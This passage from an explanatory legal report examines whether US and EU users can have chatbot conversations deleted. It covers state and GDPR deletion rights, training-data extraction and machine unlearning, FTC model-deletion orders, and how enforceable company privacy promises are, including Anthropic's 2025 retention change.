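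A company can therefore prevent a user from having a chat deleted by deidentifying it before the user asks. This is hard to do properly because people describe themselves when they write. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 customers with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at the New York Times soon traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches. A month of conversations with a chatbot usually contains more personal detail than a list of searches. If a company only disconnects a chat from the account and filters out names, the chat may not meet the legal definition of deidentified data, but the user can't prove this without seeing the copy.

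Most state laws exempt pseudonymous data from deletion requests if the company separately stores and safeguards the key that links the data to a person. A chat stored under a code number may qualify. California has no such exemption. According to Venable, Oklahoma will treat pseudonymous data as personal data when someone can reasonably link it to an identifiable person.

The GDPR exempts only anonymous data, so pseudonymous data still counts as personal. But Europeans face a practical obstacle. If a company can no longer tell whose data it holds, Article 11 frees it from deletion requests until the person supplies enough information to find the data. A user could quote the prompt word for word, if they remember it. Someone who chatted without an account may have only an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. *Let My Data Go* (2026) recounts that Adhatarao and colleagues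 sent companies requests that gave only an IP address, and that the companies denied them all because they couldn't verify the sender.

### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington has no general privacy law, but its My Health My Data Act gives users the strongest deletion right in the US. The act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health, including symptoms, diagnoses and medication. It has no revenue threshold. Unlike Maryland's definition, Washington's depends mainly on what the data reveals, so it covers a question about a rash and a prescription without anyone having to establish the company's purpose.

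Washington's My Health My Data Act lets consumers have their health data deleted whether or not they supplied it themselves. The company has 45 days to comply and can extend that once by another 45. It must delete the data from every part of its network, including archives and backups, which it must clear within six months of verifying the request. It must also notify everyone with whom it shared the data, and they must delete it too. The Act leaves out most of the exceptions in other state laws, including those for internal research and for uses the consumer expects. It does let companies use data to prevent security incidents, fraud and illegal activity, which would cover some flagged chats. Unusually, it also lets consumers sue.

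Washington's Act is more precise about backups than the GDPR, which requires erasure "without undue delay" but has no specific rule for them. But Washington's right to deletion covers only health data. If a conversation about a user's health moves on to their debts or a row with a neighbour, the company can keep that part. The Act also excludes de-identified data and people acting as employees.

The Act may protect some people outside the state, because it covers anyone whose health data a company collects in Washington and defines collecting to include processing. Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. A Georgia resident who told Microsoft's Copilot about an illness could argue that the Act applied if Microsoft processed the chat in Washington. The user would have to find out where the chat was processed, and the company is unlikely to volunteer that information.

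### California's Delete Act

California's 2023 Delete Act lets residents use a single state website to ask every registered data broker to delete their data. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days. The Act covers data from any source, whereas the CCPA's deletion right covers only data collected from the consumer, but it applies only to registered data brokers.

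This deletion system doesn't help chatbot users because it applies only to data brokers, which are businesses that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. OpenAI has a direct relationship with its users, though not with a colleague whom a user names in a prompt. Even then, it would count as a broker only if it sold the colleague's data. Connecticut is building a similar system, due by July 2028, that will also apply only to brokers.

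The Act can still affect the data AI companies get from brokers. *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* reports that California's 2026 register lists 32 brokers that sell data to developers of generative AI. A request under the Act can stop them from selling the requester's data. So far few people have used such rights. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) found that close to 150 of about 570 registered brokers received no deletion requests from Californians in their reporting period.

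### Why the GDPR binds US companies but rarely protects Americans

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to a company that handles data in connection with the activities of an office in the EU, wherever its servers are. It also applies to a company with no EU office if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge, or monitors their behaviour there. OpenAI serves Europeans through an Irish company, but the GDPR would still apply if it closed that office and kept offering ChatGPT to people in the EU.

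An American at home usually meets neither condition. A user in Ohio has a contract with OpenAI's US company, which handles the chat to provide a service in the US. The right to erasure does not depend on nationality, so an American student living in Munich has the same right as a German neighbour. The user in Ohio could rely on Article 17 by switching to the French company Mistral's chatbot, because Mistral handles its chats through its office in Paris.

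It is less clear who has the right when the user and the person they write about live on different continents. Suppose a user in Los Angeles writes about a colleague in the firm's Munich office. The colleague is in the EU, but OpenAI's US company received the name while serving a Californian. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice applied EU data protection law to a search engine run from the US because Google's Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising that paid for it. The colleague could argue that OpenAI's Irish and US businesses are just as closely linked, but the argument is weaker than in *Google Spain* because the Irish company has nothing to do with the Californian's chat.

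US state laws also apply to companies outside the state that do business there or collect data about its residents, as Solove explains. So a company in San Francisco must answer a deletion request from a Virginia resident under Virginia's law, but can ignore one from a Georgia resident.

### One chat, sent from Munich, Los Angeles and Atlanta

Suppose that three users, in Munich, Los Angeles and Atlanta, send ChatGPT the same text. Each describes a flare-up of Crohn's disease, names a colleague who has told their boss about it, and asks for a draft complaint to HR. ChatGPT saves a memory of the illness. A safety filter flags the chat, and OpenAI sets aside a copy without account details for training. On 1 March each user deletes the chat in the app and writes to ask OpenAI to delete every other copy.

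OpenAI is due to delete the ordinary log by 31 March in all three cities, under its usual 30-day schedule. The law affects what happens to the other copies.

| Copy | Munich | Los Angeles | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | OpenAI must erase it, normally by 1 April | OpenAI must delete it, normally by 15 April | The user has to delete it by hand |
| Copy flagged by the safety filter | OpenAI must show that it still needs it and that its grounds override the user's | OpenAI may keep it while reasonably necessary for security | OpenAI decides |
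| Training copy without account details | OpenAI must erase it if anyone could still reasonably identify the user and the user can help find it | Out of reach if OpenAI has properly de-identified it | OpenAI decides |
| Backups | Erasure without undue delay, with no fixed period | OpenAI may wait until it restores the backup or next uses it | OpenAI decides |

OpenAI must reply to the user in Munich by 1 April. It can extend the deadline to 1 June if the request is complex, but it must tell the user about the extension and the reason for it within the first month. If it refuses, it must explain why and tell the user about the right to complain to a regulator or go to court. The user should therefore learn, at least in outline, which copies remain and why. The request also counts as an objection to training if the user says so and explains why it matters in their case, which is easy to do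 if they have a chronic illness.

For a user in Los Angeles, OpenAI must confirm by mid-March that it has received the request, and answer it by 15 April. With an extension, it has until 30 May, two days before the longest European deadline. OpenAI must explain any refusal, but it may reasonably claim the security exception for the flagged copy, and the request does not cover de-identified text. It must also tell its contractors to delete their copies, unless an exception covers those copies too.

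Georgia has no deletion law that covers the chat, so a user in Atlanta has no legal deadline for a reply, and OpenAI breaks no deletion law if it never responds. OpenAI accepts requests from anyone, and may well treat Georgians like Californians because that is simpler. But the user can hold it only to its published promises, which already allow it to keep copies that are flagged or de-identified.

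#### The colleague's request

A month later the colleague hears about the complaint and asks OpenAI to delete their name. In each case the colleague lives in the same city as the user.

When a user in Munich writes about a colleague in a chat, Article 17 of the GDPR covers the colleague as well as the user, because the text concerns them both. OpenAI has to answer the colleague's request within a month. The text is harder to find than it would be for the user, because the colleague has no account connected to it and can't say when it was written. OpenAI can ask for more details, and if the name is common, it may not be able to tell which person a chat refers to. If it finds the flagged copy, the colleague can object to its use. The user has already asked OpenAI to delete the text, so OpenAI can't defend keeping the copy as part of someone's chat history.

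OpenAI would have a better defence for keeping the chat if the user still wanted it. The draft complaint may be evidence in a workplace dispute, and the GDPR's exceptions for free expression and legal claims could both apply. OpenAI might then replace the colleague's name in its own copies and leave the user's chat history unchanged.

The colleague's request fails in Los Angeles even if OpenAI finds the chat immediately. OpenAI collected the name from the user, not the colleague, so section 1798.105 does not cover it. Section 1798.145 of the CCPA also excludes personal information that a business keeps on behalf of another person, a description that fits a user's chat history fairly well.

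A colleague in Virginia would have a stronger claim under the wording of that state's law, which covers data obtained about someone from any source. OpenAI could reply that the law protects people only as consumers and that the chat describes the colleague at work. A colleague in Atlanta would have no right to deletion. Even Washington's health law would help only if the chat had revealed the colleague's own illness.

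### How often companies comply

In 2025, thirty-two European data protection authorities examined how controllers handle erasure requests. They contacted 7,943 controllers and received 764 answers. According to the EDPB, almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average, and a few rated it as high. Authorities that took enforcement action found that refusals were mostly justified.

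Several of the recurring problems bear directly on chat logs:

- Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers excluded them from erasure requests by default, without justification.
- Some controllers closed a person's account, kept the data in their internal systems and treated the request as fulfilled.
- Many controllers anonymised data instead of deleting it. Some of them only masked parts of it or replaced names with codes, which does not satisfy the GDPR.
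- Some applied exceptions automatically, without looking at the individual request.

The review probably makes compliance look better than it is, because controllers largely described their own practices, and many that did not reply may have feared an investigation. The review is also a poor guide to chatbot companies, since more than half of the answers came from public bodies and most respondents had not received an erasure request in two years. OpenAI and Google have hundreds of millions of users and far larger legal departments, so they are more likely to have a working procedure, but they also have many more copies of data to find.

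Researchers have tested companies more directly by sending them requests. In studies that sent GDPR requests to popular websites and businesses, between 55% and 93% replied, according to *Let My Data Go*. For *Lessons in VCR Repair* (2023), Samarin and colleagues used the CCPA to ask 109 Android app developers what data they held, and 80 of them (73%) responded. *Let My Data Go* reports that 19% did not respond, which would mean a response rate of 81%. Either figure puts the Californian result within the European range.

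Many of the app developers who replied left out types of data they had collected. Most of these studies tested access requests, which give researchers something to check. When a company confirms a deletion, researchers have no easy way to verify it. Earlier research by Herrmann and Lindemann, which Samarin and colleagues cite, found that businesses were more likely to respond to deletion requests than to access requests.

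Data brokers do worse. *Let My Data Go* describes a test in which more than 40% of registered brokers ignored access requests. According to Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026), Stanford researchers found that most brokers in California did not make required disclosures and made requests harder to submit. Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* found that, across state privacy laws, a quarter of companies and a third of data brokers failed to fulfil requests.

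Chatbot companies should find most deletion requests easier to handle than data brokers do, because their users can prove who they are by logging in. Logging in doesn't help when the person has no account, when the company has already unlinked the copy from the account, or when a colleague's name appears in someone else's chat.

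## Whether a deletion right reaches data inside a trained model

Deleting every stored copy of a chat does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. The GDPR does not define erasure for this case. Higa, Bedikian and Costa (2025) point out in *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead* that erasure traditionally meant removing particular records from an organised set of data, and that a model does not store records in that way.

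### How a chat changes a model

Zweifel-Keegan explains in *We need to talk about chatbot privacy* that the model behind a chatbot retains nothing from the prompts it answers. Saved memories are stored outside the model, but they can still be hard to remove completely because the chatbot inserts relevant ones into later conversations, and the company may log those hidden insertions. For example, deleting the memory "takes medication for high blood pressure" may leave copies in the logs of later chats.

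The model changes only if the company puts the chat into a training set. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are usually fragments of words, and the model estimates how likely each possible next token is. The error for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is close to zero if the model was nearly certain of the right token and large if it thought that token unlikely. The software then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's answers:

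new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error for that weight

Training on a single chat makes tiny changes to a vast number of the model's weights, and every later training step builds on them. Nothing in the finished model shows which part of a weight came from which chat. Deleting the chat's text afterwards doesn't change the weights, just as throwing away one exam paper doesn't change a class average that has already been calculated.

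Most of what a model learns from a chat is general, such as how people describe rashes, but a model can also memorise particular passages from its training text and reproduce them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to output hundreds of passages word for word. Some included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some came from text that appeared in only one document. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to output training text instead, and they collected more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200.

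Both studies recovered text from the internet, so they don't prove that anyone could extract a private chat. Later work by Carlini's group found that models memorise more as they get bigger and as a passage appears more often in the training data. A model is unlikely to repeat word for word a question about a rash that someone asked once. The risk is higher for someone who pastes the same account of their illness into fifty chats, especially if the company's filter misses their name.

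### Whether the weights are personal data

The case for a right to have a chat erased from a model has three premises:

1. A model contains personal data only if someone could identify a person from it, using means that people are reasonably likely to use.
2. If it does, the right to erasure covers the model as well as the training text.
3. If the right covers the model, the company must be able to comply.

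#### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

The most detailed official argument against the first premise is in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the data protection authority of Hamburg, Germany. Its example is the name Mia Müller. A model has no entry for her because the software splits the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the weights reflect only how often "ller" follows "Mü" in certain contexts. The EU's Court of Justice had treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they pointed to a particular person or that person's property. The authority argued that word fragments and the relations between them do not point to anyone in this way. It also rejected a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore a model's training data as a key restores an encrypted text.

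On this view, a user can ask a company to erase prompts and answers but cannot ask it to change the model. A firm may also use a model that its developer trained unlawfully under this view. Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar position in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

The argument about fragments would also imply that a text file can't contain personal data, since a text file is a string of numbers and none of them alone is about Mia Müller. The file as a whole can still be about her. Hamburg's argument about effort is better. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a means of identification doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate time, money and labour. Hamburg argued that extraction attacks need expertise, might break German law, and produce results that only someone with the training data can check. The $200 attack on ChatGPT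 weakens the claim about expertise, although the researchers needed a huge collection of web text to confirm their matches. Someone who already knew part of Mia Müller's story could recognise a true answer without any training data.

#### The EDPB's test

Hamburg's view did not become the EU's general rule. When Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, the EDPB answered in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it does not. Information about people can remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

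Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if two risks are both insignificant: that someone extracts training data about a person directly from the model, and that someone obtains such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must judge each model separately, considering every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The company must provide evidence, such as the steps it took to remove personal details before training and how well the model resists known attacks.

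The company bears the burden of proof, but only once a regulator asks. A user in Munich who suspects that a model has memorised their account of Crohn's disease cannot see the company's evidence, so they would have to persuade a regulator to demand it.

#### Rulings and opinions on both sides

German regulators disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. Baden-Wuerttemberg's data protection authority said in October 2024 that someone may be identifiable from the numbers in an AI system, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, reports technology lawyer David Rosenthal's argument that the answer depends on who is using the model. In his view, if a user can get information about an identifiable person out of a model and has an interest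 in doing so, the model holds personal data for that user, though perhaps not for anyone else. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* fits this view, because it held that the same coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

Courts have split on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image generator was not a copy of the photos it was trained on because it did not store them. A week later a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI, holding that its models contained song lyrics because simple prompts produced them almost word for word. The Munich court was not applying the GDPR, but its reasoning is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's claim that a model holds only abstract patterns.

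### California's AB 1008

California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025 according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*, amended the CCPA to say that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The law treats such systems as a format for personal information, alongside paper documents, video tapes and compressed files.

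The wording of California's AB 1008 was a compromise. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), an earlier draft referred to "the model weights of artificial neural networks". A coalition of industry groups objected that weights are mathematical values from which nobody can extract identifiable information. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that a language model is in effect a form of compression, like a .zip file, and that a company could use one to pass personal information to a buyer. But she agreed to replace the reference to weights with a reference to AI systems. The industry group CCIA (2024) still asked the governor to veto the bill, partly because it did not define an AI system.

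That gap matters because a chatbot is a system made up of a model, filters, an interface and stored logs, so a company could argue that the law covers only what the whole system outputs. Francis and colleagues found support for this reading in the state Assembly's analysis of the bill, which suggested that a company could comply with a deletion request by filtering the system's answers. California's privacy regulator took a broader view before the bill passed. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, told the agency's board that personal information in AI systems was already subject to deletion requests and that the bill only restated this.

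AB 1008 works better for chats than for the web pages that prompted it. Bauer-Kahan was worried about models trained on text collected from websites, but the CCPA's deletion right covered only information collected from the consumer, and the law excludes much publicly available information. Neither limit applies to a prompt, which is private and comes directly from the user. The CCPA's exemption for de-identified data may still block a deletion request if the company properly de-identified the chat before training.

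California's SB 923 will soon remove the first limit. CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026) describes the bill, which extends the deletion right to all non-exempt personal information a business has collected about someone, whatever its source. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *California Legislation End of Session Check-In* lists it as signed. Once it takes effect, the colleague in Los Angeles whose name appears in someone else's complaint to HR will have a stronger claim, though OpenAI could still argue that it keeps the chat on the user's behalf.

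As far as is publicly known, no regulator or court has used AB 1008 to make a company delete anything from a model. Individuals may have requested such deletions, but companies can answer them privately, and the CCPA generally doesn't let Californians sue over a refusal.

### Retraining, unlearning and output filters

Retraining a model from scratch without the chat is the only method certain to remove its influence, but it is also the most expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million, and no company will spend that for one person. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper version in 2021 that divides the training data among several smaller models, so the company has to retrain only one. The smaller models are less accurate, which makes the method unattractive for a leading chatbot. A company can instead leave the chat out of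 its next model, as Anthropic promises to do with deleted chats, but the current model stays unchanged until the company retires it.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining. Most methods for language models are approximate, and train the model a little further to make the unwanted text less likely. They have done badly in tests:

- Maini and colleagues (2024) trained models on facts about 200 invented authors and then tried to remove some of them. None of the methods they tested produced a model that behaved as if it had never seen the facts.
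- Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had supposedly removed, then tested them on the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on facts from their initial training, so most of the information was still in the weights.
- Zhang and colleagues (2024) rounded the weights, as companies often do to run models more cheaply. Unlearned models had kept about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and rounding raised this to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely undid it.

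These experiments used sets of facts or passages, so their failure rates may not apply to a single chat. One chat could be easier to remove because it had less influence on the model, but its removal would be harder to check. Higa and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to measure whether unlearning has worked.

An output filter blocks certain answers without changing the model. OpenAI lets people ask it to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers, but Francis and colleagues point out that the company must keep a person's details to recognise and block them. Filtering a name also affects other people who have it. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. Filters also don't help with models whose weights are public, since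 anyone can download and run them without the filter.

| Method | What happens to the weights | California Assembly's 2024 analysis | Likely view of an EU regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the chat | The company replaces them | Accepted | Erasure |
| Leaving the chat out of the next model | No change to the current model | Accepted, if excluding the data from future training is enough | A stopgap at best, unless the current model is anonymous |
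| Approximate unlearning | Small changes | Accepted | Erasure only if tests show that the data is no longer recoverable |
| Output filter | No change | Accepted | A safeguard, not erasure |

The last column is a prediction, because the EDPB has not said what counts as erasing data from a model. Its opinion lists unlearning and output filters among the extra safeguards that can help a company pass the legitimate-interest test, but does not treat them as ways to comply with Article 17. Under its anonymity test, however, if unlearning reduced both risks to an insignificant level, the model would no longer contain the person's data, so there would be nothing left to erase. A filter addresses only the risk from queries.

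Cost would not be a complete defence. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance" with the GDPR, as Francis and colleagues recount. But the EDPB lets regulators consider technical and financial feasibility when they choose a remedy, so a regulator could reasonably accept a filter now and a clean model later. The Council's October 2026 position on reforming the GDPR would similarly allow blocking leftover sensitive data instead of deleting it.

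### US orders to delete models

The FTC has ordered companies to delete whole models, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The remedy began with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. In 2019 the FTC ordered the firm, by then bankrupt, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

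The first such settlement was apparently with Everalbum in 2021, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021). The FTC alleged that the company, whose Ever app stored people's photos, had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them indefinitely. Chatbot users fear similar treatment of their conversations. Everalbum had also turned on face recognition automatically, with no way to turn it off, for everyone except users in three US states and the EU. The settlement required it to delete the photos it had kept from closed accounts, along with all models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

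In 2022 the FTC applied algorithmic disgorgement to children's data for the first time, in a case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over its diet app Kurbo. Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* notes that, unlike a fine, the remedy stops a company from profiting further from data it should not have collected. King and colleagues counted three companies subject to the remedy, but there were at least two more. In 2023 the FTC required Amazon's doorbell company Ring to delete models derived from customers' private videos, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete algorithms built on photos from its face-recognition system. Ring is the closest parallel to a chatbot company because it used recordings from inside people's homes to improve its software without their consent.

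These orders can go further than the EU's approach because they depend on how the company obtained the data, not on what the model contains. The Everalbum order covered any model developed "in whole or in part" from the users' facial data. The FTC did not have to prove that anyone could recover a face from the model, so Hamburg's argument would have been no defence. The EDPB also accepts that regulators can order a company to erase a model it trained unlawfully, but only if this is proportionate and the company cannot erase just the unlawfully used data. When judging proportionality, regulators may consider whether the company can fix the breach itself, for example by retraining the model. If the company makes the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its later use. In 2024 Ireland's regulator settled for a permanent promise from the social network X not to train its Grok chatbot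 on certain posts by Europeans, and announced no duty to delete existing models.

The FTC has become less willing to use this remedy. In September 2025 it settled with a Chinese maker of toy robots, which had to delete children's data it had collected unlawfully, according to Alston & Bird (2025). Melton reports in *FTC Order Underscores Growing Focus on Children's Privacy* that in December the FTC required Illuminate Education, a school software company, to delete data it no longer needed. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required no deletion. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) quote FTC commissioner Mark Meador, who called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures" but said that all options remained available.

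Meador was speaking on the day the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match. In 2014 OkCupid had given the face-recognition company Clarifai nearly three million users' photos, contrary to its own privacy policy. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices for 20 years, but does not require them to delete anything. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai, which was not a defendant, told the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and then told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models.

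Users can't sue under the FTC Act to have a model deleted, because only the government can enforce that law. Washington's My Health My Data Act lets consumers sue, and a judge could in principle order a company to stop using a model built on their health data. Copyright owners are in a stronger position because the Copyright Act lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies. The New York Times has asked a federal court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporate its articles.

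## Terms of service and privacy policies as the source of users' rights

The FTC acted against Everalbum for allegedly breaking its own promise to delete people's photos. In states without a general privacy law in force, most adults who want a chat deleted can rely only on a promise like that. By Francis's population figures, more than half of Americans live in such states. How well such a promise protects them depends on whether a court would enforce it and how easily the company can change it.

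### Whether a US court would enforce the promise

Courts readily treat terms of service as a contract, because the company provides a service and the user agrees to rules in return. They are less sure about privacy policies, in which the company mostly describes its own conduct and the user promises nothing. In 2004 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed a claim that Northwest Airlines had broken its privacy policy by giving passenger records to NASA. The judge saw the policy as a general statement and noted that the passengers did not claim to have read it. In 2020 the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that Facebook's data policy was not a contract, because it informed users without asking them to commit to anything.

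Other courts have enforced privacy policies, especially where a company's terms of service incorporate them. The scholars who drafted the American Law Institute's restatement of consumer contract law, an influential summary of court decisions, reported that most courts took this view. Gregory Klass, a law professor at Georgetown University, reread the decisions in 2019 and found much weaker support for that view.

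According to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, the privacy policy "does not form part of these Terms", and the terms are the entire agreement. OpenAI can therefore argue that its 30-day deletion schedule is not a contractual promise. Users do agree in the terms not to take disputes to court, so they may be more firmly bound than the company. They could reply that they rely on the policy when they decide what to type. US law enforces some promises solely because people relied on them, but few users could show that they had read the policy.

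A user who gets past that point must usually also prove a loss. Contract law mostly compensates people for money they would have had if the other side had kept its word. After JetBlue gave millions of passenger records to a defence contractor in 2002, a federal court in New York was willing to assume that the airline's privacy policy was a contract. It still dismissed the claim in 2005, because a loss of privacy was not an economic loss. A chatbot user whose messages about Crohn's disease are kept longer than promised has usually lost no money either. A subscriber can argue that part of the fee was for privacy they didn't receive, but someone on the free plan can't. Some courts award a token sum without proof of loss, but federal courts separately require a concrete injury before they will hear a case.

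Companies can more easily prove that users agreed to the terms. Clicking "I agree" beside a link to them nearly always counts as consent. Using a website with a link at the bottom of the page usually does not, as the San Francisco appeals court held in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014). The same court ruled in 2007 that a phone company could not add an arbitration clause by posting new terms online, because customers had no reason to keep checking the page. If a company emails its customers about a change and they keep using the service, a judge is much more likely to find that they accepted it. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes that significantly disadvantage users, while other changes take effect as soon as it posts them. Users who disagree with a change must stop using the service.

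### What the promises cover

Even if a judge enforced a privacy policy, the judge could enforce only what the company had put in it. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), Christakis, a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, compared the policies, help pages and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and xAI's Grok as of February 2026. Christakis concluded that all five companies train on consumers' chats by default, although DeepSeek's documents leave its default unclear.

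Opting out of training has greater drawbacks for some users than for others. ChatGPT users who opt out keep their chat history. Gemini users have to switch off a setting called "Keep Activity", which also stops Google from saving their chats, so those who like to reread old conversations have a reason to leave training on. DeepSeek promises an opt-out but doesn't clearly explain where to find it. People who use Grok on the social network X can switch off training, but since January 2026 X's terms have given the company a licence to use prompts and answers "for any purpose", which appears to weaken the opt-out.

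All five companies also promise in some form not to sell users' data. Christakis regards these promises as genuine, in that the companies do not hand chats to others for those others' own commercial use. But the companies mostly phrase them in the terms of US state privacy laws, which define a sale narrowly, and a chat can travel a long way without one:

- Cloud hosts, support firms and reviewers may handle chats. The policies list such "service providers" by category and rarely identify which of them can read the text. The GDPR itself binds these firms to the company's instructions. A user in Atlanta depends on a contract between the company and its vendor, to which the user is not a party.
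- Gemini can pass information to Google Maps, Gmail and other Google services, which then use it under Google's general privacy policy.
- OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026 with US users on its Free and Go plans. By default it may draw on past chats and saved memories to choose them. Advertisers receive only aggregate figures, so this is not a sale. OpenAI does not show ads near health topics, but Christakis found no clear commitment to keep sensitive details out of profiling altogether.

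Companies also word some promises so that they can withdraw them. In the same month, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of ads, and said it would be open about its reasons if it needed to revisit the decision.

### How Anthropic changed its retention period in 2025

Until the summer of 2025, Anthropic generally did not train on consumers' chats unless they sent feedback, and it kept chat data in its back-end systems for 30 days. Christakis calls this a significant selling point for people who cared about privacy. An earlier revision, recorded in Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*, had introduced the 30-day default.

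On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max users. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company would keep chats for five years if users allowed training, and for 30 days, as before, if they did not. Business customers and developers kept their existing terms.

ICAI's *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes the pop-up window shown to existing users, which had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, already set to "On". Users could postpone the decision by clicking "Not now", but after a deadline of 28 September, later moved to 8 October, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Someone who clicked "Accept" without noticing the switch agreed to training and to a retention period about 60 times as long. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent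 model for personal data usage* (2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out consent.

Anthropic applied the new rules only to new and resumed chats. If a user resumed a chat from June, the new setting also covered what they had typed under the old policy. Christakis reads the company's documents to mean that deleting a chat overrides the five-year retention period, though in the August notice Anthropic promises only to keep deleted chats out of future training.

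An American who disliked Anthropic's change could turn off the training setting, delete chats or leave the service, though turning the setting off late stopped only future training. A lawsuit for breach of contract would have been weak because Anthropic had announced the change, had users click to accept it and mostly left old chats alone. The best argument concerned old chats that users resumed, but Anthropic could have replied that its notice mentioned them. A Californian could also have argued that five years was longer than reasonably necessary to keep chats, but only state officials could have enforced that rule.

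European users faced the same choice about training, but those who missed it had more options afterwards. Anthropic needed a legitimate interest for the training, so users could object to it months later. They could also ask for erasure, or challenge the five-year retention period as longer than the purpose required. For a resumed chat, they could argue that training was incompatible with the purpose for which Anthropic had first collected the text. If Anthropic refused, they could take any of these complaints to a data protection authority.

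### The FTC's rule against retroactive changes

An American could also have complained to the FTC, which has opposed retroactive changes to privacy policies since 2004. Its first such case, that year, was against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. Gateway had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' details without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting marketers these details, including the age ranges and gender of customers' children. Two months later it rewrote the policy to allow this and kept renting out details it had collected under the old one.

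The FTC treated Gateway's original promise as deceptive, along with its failure to announce the change as it had said it would. It treated the retroactive use of the new policy as unfair. "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played," said Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau. Under US law a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004), the injury was unwanted mail and telemarketing calls. The settlement barred Gateway from sharing the older data, or applying later changes to data it already held, without customers' express opt-in consent. Gateway also gave up the $4,608 it had earned.

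Twenty years later the agency applied the same idea to AI. *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a blog post by FTC staff, warned that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and discloses this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The post cited Gateway and a 2023 case against a genetic testing company that had similarly widened its data sharing. It also acknowledged that switching services can be difficult, so users "may lack recourse" when a company attracts them with privacy promises and then drops those promises. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* called the warning late, pointing to a change Google had made to its policy the previous July.

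Anthropic announced its change openly, and the change was mostly not retroactive, so it probably fell outside the warning. The change is easier to challenge for resumed chats, because the FTC required Gateway to get express opt-in consent, and it is doubtful that clicking "Accept" with the training switch already on qualifies. The FTC would also have had to show an injury, which is harder to do for longer storage than for repeated sales calls. The Gateway order bound only Gateway, and FTC staff blog posts are not binding. In most states, a company can lawfully keep future chats for longer if it announces the change clearly and waits before applying it.

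### Dispute clauses for US and EU users

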